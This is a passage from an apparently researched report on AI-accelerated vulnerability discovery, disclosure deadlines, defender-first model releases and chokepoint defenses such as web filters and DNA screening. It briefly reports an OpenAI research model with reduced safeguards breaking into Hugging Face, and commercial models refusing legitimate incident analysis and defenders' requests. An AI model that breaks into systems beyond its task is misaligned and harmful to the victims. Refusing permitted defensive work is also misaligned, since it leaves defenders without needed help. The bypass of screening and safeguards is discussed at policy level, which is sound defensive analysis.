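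Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with current open-source embargoes. Schneier (2026) relayed the argument in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. A reader there summarized Madhavapeddy's proposals to develop fixes privately, release continuously, and filter out attacks on unpatched software.

Maintainers used to owe prompt attention to people who reported flaws in confidence, because those people were doing them a favor. Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that this no longer holds, because one person's silence about a flaw is worth little if other people's models will find it anyway.

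### The new deadlines

Under a policy announced on November 13, 2026, Project Zero publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) gives faster rediscovery as one reason for the change. Another is the team's workload, since it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year and can't negotiate over each one.

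At first the new policy gives some developers more time. Under the old rule, a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50, but now it becomes public on day 90. A flaw fixed on day 85 used to become public on day 115, but now it also becomes public on day 90. Each day sooner that a developer finishes the fix now gives users an extra day to install it before the details become public.

Three days later Anthropic cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. It keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

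The two organizations disagree about the value of secrecy after a fix comes out. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. Silvanovich thinks such a wait is no longer meaningful, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users a false sense of safety. Mythos Preview failed with more than half of the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's tests, so withholding details probably still slows some attackers, though it does little against those with the best models.

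### What if the maintainers can't keep up?

A volunteer project may be unable to meet any of these deadlines. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to a comment that Willison quotes. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

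A longer deadline does not solve this. If 30 valid reports arrive each month and a maintainer can fix 20, in order of arrival, the backlog grows by ten a month. Reports start to miss a 30-day deadline after about two months and a 90-day deadline after about six. From then on, new reports miss both deadlines. More people, better tools or fewer reports would help. Anthropic says it sends a proposed patch where possible and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

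Some companies told Project Zero that strict deadlines could also lead them to fix flaws the team reported before more dangerous ones reported by others, or to stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible. The gradual schedule is a response to these concerns. Hurrying is also risky because fixes are sometimes incomplete. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

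Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because anyone skilled enough to turn its report into a real attack could find flaws without help. That argument is weaker now that a model can do much of the work of turning a report into an attack. The 30-day deadline of 2028 is therefore a gamble that the threat of publication will speed up fixes enough to outweigh the harm from flaws published before they are fixed.

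Maintainers can also refuse to keep flaws secret. The volunteer in charge of libxml2, a component in a great many programs, rejected embargoes in 2025 (Brockmeier, 2025, *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*). Treating security flaws like any other bug saves work and lets more people review the fix, but it exposes every user from the moment the fix appears in public. Developing the fix privately avoids that exposure but leaves fewer people to review it, and works best for a company that can send the finished fix straight to its users. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers don't control the systems their software runs on.

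Even the old rule gave limited protection to owners who install fixes late. It allowed 30 days between the release of a fix and the publication of the flaw's details. In that time, 63% of systems would get the fix if the number still waiting halved every three weeks, but only 19% would if it halved every 100 days. Keeping a flaw secret only until the fix is released does little for late installers. They need protection that works before they patch, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, and Silvanovich expects more developers to use such temporary measures.

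## Should defenders get a new AI model before everyone else?

When a new AI model can find thousands of security flaws, its developer can let selected defenders use it before everyone else. This practice, called defender-first release, holds back the model itself, whereas an embargo hides one flaw until there is a fix. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each tried a version of it in 2026. Theoretical models suggest that a head start often helps, but it does little for system owners who take months to install fixes. The head start can also be short. In April, a rival released a comparable model about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

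### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 50 organizations could use its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Many had already had access for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share as much of what they learned as they could.

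Anthropic set no end date for the partners' head start. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and it would release similar models only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The length of the head start therefore depended on progress with safeguards rather than on how many systems the partners had fixed.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, so the program had reached at most about 0.1% of them.

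In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program with three levels of access, and other security professionals can apply to join it. The program is open only to customers on paid plans (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

### Daybreak

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public around April 23, with restrictions that depended on the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. For ordinary users, the model refused to write an exploit, even for a published flaw. For vetted defenders, it would write one so they could test their own fix, but it still refused to attack other people's systems. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version that refused least, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

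These versions became part of Daybreak, a program that CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully controlled. In August OpenAI split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general model, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and requires legal assurances about that use. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a physical security key.

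OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which the Red model complied with 95% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, compared with 2% for the Blue version and 1.5% for the ordinary public version. Joining Blue therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work, because the model itself refused even without the filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates.

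OpenAI also gave defenders a head start with GPT-6 Astra in September. It had delayed the model by some weeks because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Daybreak organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations in it.

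### Where the US government comes in

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary early-access system. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and that developers and officials choose those partners together. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that a classified benchmark determines which models the order covers.

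The system soon looked less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic federal ban in June on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

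The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So outsiders can't check how officials decide whom to trust.

### Why is a model harder to hold back than a flaw?

There is no single date when all the flaws a model can find will have been fixed, because nobody knows how many it can find, and its successor will probably find some that it missed. The developer has to choose another reason to end the defenders' head start, such as better safeguards or a competitor's release.

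The companies in an embargo have at least agreed to wait. Anthropic had no such agreement with OpenAI or with Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI.

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | About 50 organizations, to Mythos Preview |
| About April 23 | 16 | The public, to GPT-5.5 with safeguards |
| June 2 | 56 | About 150 more organizations, to Mythos Preview |
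| October 6 | 182 | Vetted applicants, to Mythos 5.1 |
| November 4 | 211 | Anyone, to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, by Moonshot's promised date |

GPT-5.5 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. By that measure, Glasswing's partners had a clear lead only from the weeks before the announcement until 16 days after it. Their practical advantage lasted longer, because GPT-5.5's safeguards kept ordinary users from using some of its abilities. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, had removed much of that advantage by November.

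Both American companies loosened their restrictions as comparable models appeared. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and capable, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. In August Anthropic extended Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders through other companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

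Attackers may not need a model as good as the defenders'. The criminal behind the PaperCut campaign used a DeepSeek model to break into hundreds of installations. Keeping Mythos private did little, if anything, to delay that kind of attack.

### What are the odds of finishing in time?

A head start protects a system only if its defenders finish deploying their defense before attackers get a comparable model and before the public release. Commey calculates the chance of this from the daily rate m at which defenders finish, the daily rate s at which attackers get a comparable model, and the length w of the head start in days.

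The chance of finishing around day t is proportional to m · e^(−mt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute on that day is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from day 0 to day w gives

m/(m + s) · (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

Lohn and Jackson's average installation time, 144 days, could serve as the average deployment time. The midpoint of AISI's latest open-weight lag, 5.5 months, could serve as attackers' average wait for a substitute model. With these values, defenders who get a six-month head start have about a 49% chance of finishing in time. An endless head start raises that chance only to 54%, because attackers often find a substitute first.

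| Head start | Deployment takes 144 days on average | Deployment takes 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 36% |
| 30 days | 17% | 59% |
| 6 months | 49% | 85% |
| No end | 54% | 85% |

Defenders who need 30 days on average do better with a 30-day head start than defenders who need 144 days do with an unlimited one. The kind of system therefore matters a great deal. With a six-month head start, the fix arrives in time in 97% of cases for a browser with a half-life of three days, and in 27% of cases for Cisco's network equipment, which has a half-life of 232 days.

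These odds may be too high, because the 144 days cover only installation. If defenders first need 30 days on average to find and fix the flaw, their highest possible chance of finishing first falls from 54% to 46%. But if attackers always needed exactly 5.5 months, instead of a random time with that average, 69% of defenders would finish first.

Commey's own baseline is more favorable. Deployment takes about as long, 146 days on average, but attackers need 1.05 years to find a substitute. The best head start in the model is then 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, and 72% of defenders finish in time. Commey chose the deployment and substitution rates for illustration.

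A government review can use up part of defenders' head start. Suppose a developer will release a model publicly in six months, and officials get it now, 30 days before other defenders. If attackers are already working on a substitute, the other defenders' chance of finishing in time falls from 49% to 39%. With the 90-day review in the draft order, it would fall to 22%. These figures assume the review does not slow attackers down, but it might slow those who would copy the model by training on its outputs, because they need access to it first.

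### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a new model can delay defenders more than attackers. Commey compares how long each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. At the paper's discount rate, permanent access from today counts as 2.86 years. If the developer keeps the model restricted, sophisticated attackers still get the equivalent of 2.09 years through substitutes, while ordinary defenders get 1.90. Restriction therefore reduces the defenders' total by 0.95 years and the attackers' by 0.77.

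In this model, the comparison depends only on which group finds substitutes faster. Commey also gives an example with the opposite result, in which defenders take eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers take five years. At a one-year horizon, a public release then adds 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute by then.

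A release that helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers may still do more harm than good, because it also helps opportunistic attackers. Commey therefore scores four policies on benefits, misuse and permanent losses. The table gives each policy's score under the baseline assumptions and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Baseline score | Came first |
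|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe, coming first in 38% of cases in the top quarter of the misuse range, compared with 2.5% in the bottom quarter.

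Defender-first release wins narrowly in the baseline, and that result doesn't directly support what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their leading models. In Commey's version of defender-first release, the developer eventually publishes the weights. But Glasswing's partners and the later public users reached Anthropic's models through hosted services, which count as controlled access.

### How long should the head start be?

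Landolt and colleagues treat the length of the head start as a move in a game. The AI developer chooses how long to keep its new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few flaws for 48 rounds of seven days each, and the developer anticipates how they will play. (Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.)

In each round, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Coverage then grows by about 11 percentage points a week, reaching every system after nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a shipped patch. The attacker can then strike in every round, and the damage is proportional to the share of systems still unprotected.

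A step that succeeds 25% of the time takes four rounds on average. The average times below are the sum of the times for each step for a single flaw, excluding attacks that work backward from a patch.

| Defender has | Attacker has | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
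| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3 weeks. Giving the model only to the defender lets the patch ship before the exploit is ready.

In the full game, the defender scores −13.22 if both sides have Mythos Preview and −9.47 if the attacker has only Opus 4.6. One point is roughly the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unprotected flaw. Limiting the attacker to Opus 4.6 also lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26.

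The −9.47 figure is for the case where the attacker never gets the better model. The paper also sets the developer's loss from waiting at 0.05 points a week. With that loss included, the best head start is 24 rounds (168 days) when there are two flaws, but only 12 rounds when there is one. The 24-round head start improves the defender's score by 3.48 points compared with immediate public release.

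The chances of success are AI estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and judged how often each model would complete each step in a week. When the researchers varied these estimates at random, some head start was best in 80–95% of cases, depending on which two models they compared. But they based the variation on how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Since all five were the same model, they probably shared many errors, so the true uncertainty is likely larger.

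The game also assumes that attackers can't get the new capability until the developer releases the model. If they instead find a substitute after 5.5 months on average, as in the earlier example, the chance that they still lack one after 168 days is only 37%, and the expected exclusive period shrinks to 106 days.

A 168-day head start for Glasswing would have lasted until September 22, five months after the public began using GPT-5.5. The result is therefore best read as the head start a developer should choose if no rival can catch up.

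Landolt and colleagues also compared the effects of the five abilities on the outcome, and found that faster patch testing and patch writing helped the defender more than faster discovery of flaws. If that is right, a developer choosing partners should consider how quickly they can test and ship a fix, as well as how much code they have to search.

### Who should get in?

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who study AI policy, suggest two ways to choose which defenders get a new model first. A developer can start with companies that serve many customers, such as cloud and security providers, or with organizations whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and power utilities. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they argue that the first Glasswing group was weighted heavily toward large American companies, and that many hospitals, utilities and ports lack the staff to use such a model even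 if they get access.

The first approach makes good use of a short head start, because one company can protect thousands of customers that would never qualify for early access themselves. OpenAI lets security companies build its models into their products for this reason. But a hospital that doesn't buy those products gains little. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments pay for tools that suit such organizations and send engineers to install them. They cite a US program spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch software flaws in hospitals.

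Small open-source maintainers have a different problem, which is a lack of time to fix the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) says some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model. Credits can help maintainers write and check fixes, but someone still has to review the results. For an overworked volunteer, paid help may be worth more than early access.

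Developers outside the program also lose the ordinary benefits of a better model. Willison, who supported a large effort to fix flaws before attackers found them, called the lack of a general release bad news for everyone except trusted partners.

Foreign defenders also risk having Washington cut off their access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos Preview. Ten days after Project Glasswing expanded, foreigners lost access to Fable 5. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says GPT-5.6 at first went only to a few US companies. A European power company that relies on an American model for its defenses therefore needs a backup.

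Even American defenders may need an open-weight model. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that the company's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. OpenAI's investigation found that the break-in was mainly the work of one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

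Commercial motives make it harder to judge a developer's decision to restrict a model. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income and gives the developer data about its customers, even if it gives defenders no extra time. Open release can be just as self-interested, since giving a model away can undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by its misuse. The choice of which partners get early access also affects competition among their customers and rivals. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that early access could become a competitive advantage, although the government had not defined who counts as a trusted partner.

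Developers could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing better records. Commey argues that without data on when defenses were deployed, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that protected no one. For Glasswing, the most useful figure would be the share of affected systems that had the partners' fixes when GPT-5.5 came out, and again when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

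## Are defenses at a few central points faster than updates on every machine?

A head start helps most when a defender can protect many systems at once. A company that filters web traffic can block an attack on millions of websites by changing one set of rules. This filtering is a chokepoint defense, which protects systems at one of a few central points that traffic or goods pass through. A patch is an endpoint defense, which protects only the system where someone installs it.

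The difference was clear in December 2025, when developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build their pages. An outsider could take over a server with one request and no password. In *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, the web hosting company Vercel says that it warned Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and several other companies beforehand, and that every major hosting platform had some protection in place by the time of the announcement. On December 8, five days later, the Shadowserver Foundation still counted 644,000 vulnerable domains, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw CVE-2025-55182 exploited for remote code execution*. One owner can have many domains, but patching them all still required a very large number of separate decisions.

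Automatic updates fall between central defenses and manual updates. One developer sends the update, but each machine has to be switched on, download it and often restart. This is why even Chrome's automatic updates took up to three days to reach half of its users.

### How quickly can a central defense start working?

For React2Shell, web filters were ready before the first observed attacks. A researcher reported the flaw privately on November 29. Cloudflare (2025) switched on its filter for free and paying customers at 5 p.m. GMT on December 2 and published its notice about 21 hours later. It saw no attempted attacks in between. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) supports this with independent data from 635 unused internet addresses, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. It reports no attempts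 before the disclosure and a rapid rise afterward. An attacker who aimed only at chosen victims would not have shown up in either record.

The filter for Log4Shell came later relative to the attacks, because nobody had warned the filtering companies. Cloudflare received a report on the afternoon of December 9, 2021, and had its first rule running 17 hours later. By then attackers had been scanning the internet for most of a day.

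Filtering companies have since received early warnings about other flaws. WordPress told Cloudflare about two serious flaws before releasing the fixes in July 2026, according to Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare also had filters running for PHP2Shell before its public disclosure (Cloudflare, 2026). Sometimes no new rules are needed. When flaws that could knock a website offline were disclosed in May, rules written for earlier flaws already blocked them, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

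Internet providers and other network operators can block traffic too. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, many began blocking it within an hour. But the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Blocking reduced the congestion the worm caused but came too late to prevent most infections.

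Package registries, the online catalogs where developers download software components, are another central point. In September 2025 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of 18 popular packages to npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The malicious versions stayed up for about two hours and in that time reached one in ten of the cloud environments that the security company Wiz examined. A registry can stop further downloads, but it can't delete copies that developers have already installed.

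| Defense | Case | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Web filter, with early warning | React2Shell, 2025 | 21 hours before the filter company's public notice |
| Web filter, without early warning | Log4Shell, 2021 | 17 hours after the first report |
| Blocking by network operators | Slammer, 2003 | About an hour after the outbreak began |
| Removal from a package registry | npm, 2025 | About 2 hours after upload |
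| Automatic browser update | Chrome, 2009 | Half of users within 3 days |
| Patching by owners | React2Shell, 2025 | About half of systems by mid-December |

The last row uses another Wiz estimate, quoted in Briefly's *Half of exposed React servers remain unpatched amid attacks*. Owners patched half of the vulnerable systems in about two weeks, which is fast for patching by owners, but attacks had begun within hours.

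### How much does a filter help?

Suppose a patch and a working attack both appear on day 0, and owners take an average of 144 days to install the patch, as in Lohn and Jackson's model. The share of machines still unpatched on day t is e^(−t/144), so the average machine's exposure over the first 100 days is

144 · (1 − e^(−100/144)) ≈ 72 days

A filter that blocks 60% of attacks from the first day cuts this to the equivalent of about 29 days. The table compares the filter with installing updates five times faster.

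| Days of exposure per machine | First week | First 100 days | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching alone | 6.8 | 72 | 133 |
| Patching five times faster | 6.2 | 28 | 29 |
| Ordinary patching plus the filter | 2.7 | 29 | 53 |

Over 100 days, this mediocre filter helps about as much as patching five times faster. It does much better than faster patching in the first week, when faster patching has barely started to help, but worse over a year, because it never closes the flaw. Using both brings the 100-day figure down to 11.

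A filter can block only the attack traffic that passes through it. If that traffic is a share p of the total, the 100-day figure becomes 72 · (1 − 0.6p).

| Share of attacks passing the filter | Exposure over 100 days |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29 days |
| 90% | 33 days |
| 50% | 50 days |
| 20% | 63 days |
| None | 72 days |

A perfect filter on half of the traffic would leave 36 days, so a 60% filter on all of it is better.

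These averages can be too optimistic. At 50%, half of the machines have 29 days of exposure and the other half still have 72, and an attacker who can choose victims will pick the second half. The calculation also assumes that "blocks 60% of attacks" means the filter stops 60% of attackers however often they try. If each attempt instead had an independent 40% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once in 92% of cases.

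### What gets past a filter?

The 60% figure is invented, and the React2Shell records aren't enough to calculate a real one. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million requests that matched its rules in just under nine days. But several of the tools that sent the most requests appear to belong to security teams looking for vulnerable servers. The count also excludes attacks the filter didn't recognize.

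A filter has to recognize an attack by its form, and attackers can change the form. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its filter, and 116 researchers found 20. It updated the filter 20 times in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to 30 minutes. A company that patches millions of separate machines can't correct a mistake that quickly. But Vercel could respond only to methods that someone reported.

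Vercel also added a second defense inside the running websites. It covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and records any attack that gets past the filter. Vercel concludes from those records that the filter was highly effective, though it sells the filter and did not publish the number of failures. Attacks succeeded elsewhere, and by mid-December Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*.

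A central filter cannot stop attacks that do not pass through it. Cloudflare, for example, protects only websites that route their traffic through it. Cloudflare's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* warns that even machines that did not face the internet needed the Log4Shell patch, because the text that triggered the flaw could reach them from other systems. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes the PHP2Shell campaign, which broke into firewalls. Firewalls are themselves a central defense for the networks behind them, but a website filter would not have protected them because they usually connect to the internet directly.

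Installing a filter before a flaw is disclosed can also reveal the flaw, since an attacker who sees what the filter blocks may guess what it protects against. Tsai raises this risk about PHP2Shell. *WAF Release* (2025) records that Cloudflare first gave its React2Shell rule a vague description and added the flaw's name only after the disclosure.

Stricter filters block more legitimate traffic. Two days after the React2Shell disclosure, Cloudflare tried to inspect a larger part of each request for all its customers. False alarms rose sharply, so it stopped applying this change automatically and now offers it to paying customers on request.

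False alarms are worse when whoever orders the blocking isn't harmed by them. Since early 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked some of Cloudflare's addresses during football matches, under a court order the Spanish league obtained against illegal streams. Many unrelated websites share those addresses and go offline too. A central point that can block attacks can also block anything else that passes through it, and its operator, or a government with power over the operator, decides what counts as harmful.

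### What happens when the center fails?

The work on React2Shell also caused an outage on December 5, 2025. For about 25 minutes, websites that account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned only errors. The new filter rules were not at fault (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually rolling out a change to inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a different system that changes every server within seconds. Switching it off this way triggered an error that had gone unnoticed in older code for years.

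A mistake in a central defense spreads as fast as the protection does, but engineers can also reverse it quickly. In this case, they undid the change in one place, and traffic was back to normal a minute later.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 lasted much longer because customers could not repair their computers centrally. On July 19 the company sent a faulty file to its security program on Windows computers. Like other automatic updates, this one needed only one decision to go out. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. A computer that crashes each time it starts often can't download a correction, so recovery took millions of separate repairs, many of which staff had to do by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again by July 29, ten days later.

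Both companies could have limited the damage by starting with a small group of machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay adds little exposure to most attacks, but it would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files gradually.

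Cloudflare had an earlier and longer outage on November 18, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare (2025) made preventing such failures its top priority. One of its plans is to let traffic through unfiltered when part of the filter breaks. Websites would stay online during a failure but lose their protection, so an attacker who could cause the failure would get past the filter. Cloudflare says some of its services will probably let customers choose whether to block traffic or let it through when the filter fails, and a bank and a news site might reasonably choose differently.

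### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies are a similar central point in biology. Most laboratories order DNA from them instead of making it themselves, and many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous genes. One company's screening covers all its customers, and the laboratories don't have to install anything.

Researchers have already used AI to get around this defense. In the Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They then ran the matching DNA sequences through the screening programs that companies use. The programs recognized the original proteins well but missed many of the variants. The researchers did not make any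 of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

The team treated the problem like a software flaw. The project began in late 2023, and the team spent about ten months working in confidence with DNA companies and the developers of the screening programs. The developers wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared in October 2025. After the fixes, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. An independent organization now controls access to the sensitive data.

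The secrecy lasted about two years, far longer than the 90 days that software developers usually get. Most of the known delay was spent preparing a fix. Once it was ready, only a few developers and companies had to adopt it, whereas people take a long time to install a typical software patch.

Screening misses DNA orders placed with companies that don't screen, just as a web filter misses traffic that doesn't pass through it. Members of the main industry group, who have agreed to screen, supply an estimated 80% of the market. If dangerous orders were spread randomly across the market and these members detected 97% of the ones they received, screening would catch about 78% of all dangerous orders. But someone with bad intentions would look for a company that doesn't screen, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

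Only a legal requirement on every supplier would close that gap, and at the start of 2026 screening was still largely voluntary. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but it did not bind other buyers. In May 2025 an executive order set a 90-day deadline for replacing the framework, which the government missed. Britain had voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, but EU lawmakers must adopt the proposal before it takes effect.

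### Are safeguards on AI models a chokepoint?

The safeguards on a hosted AI model work much like a web filter. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so a new rule applies to all users at once. The safeguards also have the same limits, including false alarms. Hugging Face's staff, for example, met refusals when they tried to analyze a break-in.

Attackers who switch to open-weight models bypass this central point. Suppose all attackers use a hosted model whose safeguards stop 90% of them. If half switch to an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards, the share of attackers who get the help they want rises from 10% to 55%, even though the hosted model's safeguards still stop 90% of those who remain.

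They therefore protect mainly against what hosted models can do and open-weight models can't. That protection lasted about five months for the abilities Mythos 5 showed on simulated networks. It probably still matters for the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger. Cloud companies could also refuse to rent criminals the computers that large open-weight models need, but they would first have to identify the criminals among their many legitimate customers.

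Central defenses closer to the target don't depend on which model the attacker used. A web filter can block an exploit written with an open-weight model, and the AI tools in the DNA study were freely available. If models keep spreading within months, a company or government that wants a lasting central defense has more reason to invest in these defenses than in model refusals.

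## Will attacks surge before AI-hardened software becomes normal?

A filter blocks attacks on a flaw but leaves the flaw in the software. AI may eventually let developers remove most flaws before releasing a program, which would favor defenders. But AI first exposes the flaws in decades of existing software, possibly faster than anyone can repair them. If so, attacks should rise for some time and then fall.

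In May 2026, Anthropic warned of an interim period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, and predicted that important code would afterward be much harder to attack. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron suggest in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that AI might first increase attackers' advantage and later become a routine part of software development that repairs flaws before release, though they call this speculation. The programmer jyn stresses the near-term danger, arguing that cheap open-weight models leave defenders little time and that the hard part is deploying fixes.

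Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, dismissed the danger from Claude Mythos Preview as marketing, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). He had two of Anthropic's cheaper models search for flaws, and in two minutes, for 75 cents, they found eight, including two that Mythos Preview had also found. That result is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is uniquely dangerous, but if anything it makes a surge in attacks seem more likely, because attackers can use cheap public models too.

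Josh Aas writes in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain overall. Schneier argues in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that AI favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly, but defenders can't yet do this for much of the world's software.

### Where do the flaws pile up?

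Each flaw starts out hidden. Someone finds it, a developer fixes it, and owners install the fix until it is in place everywhere. Flaws pile up at the slowest step.

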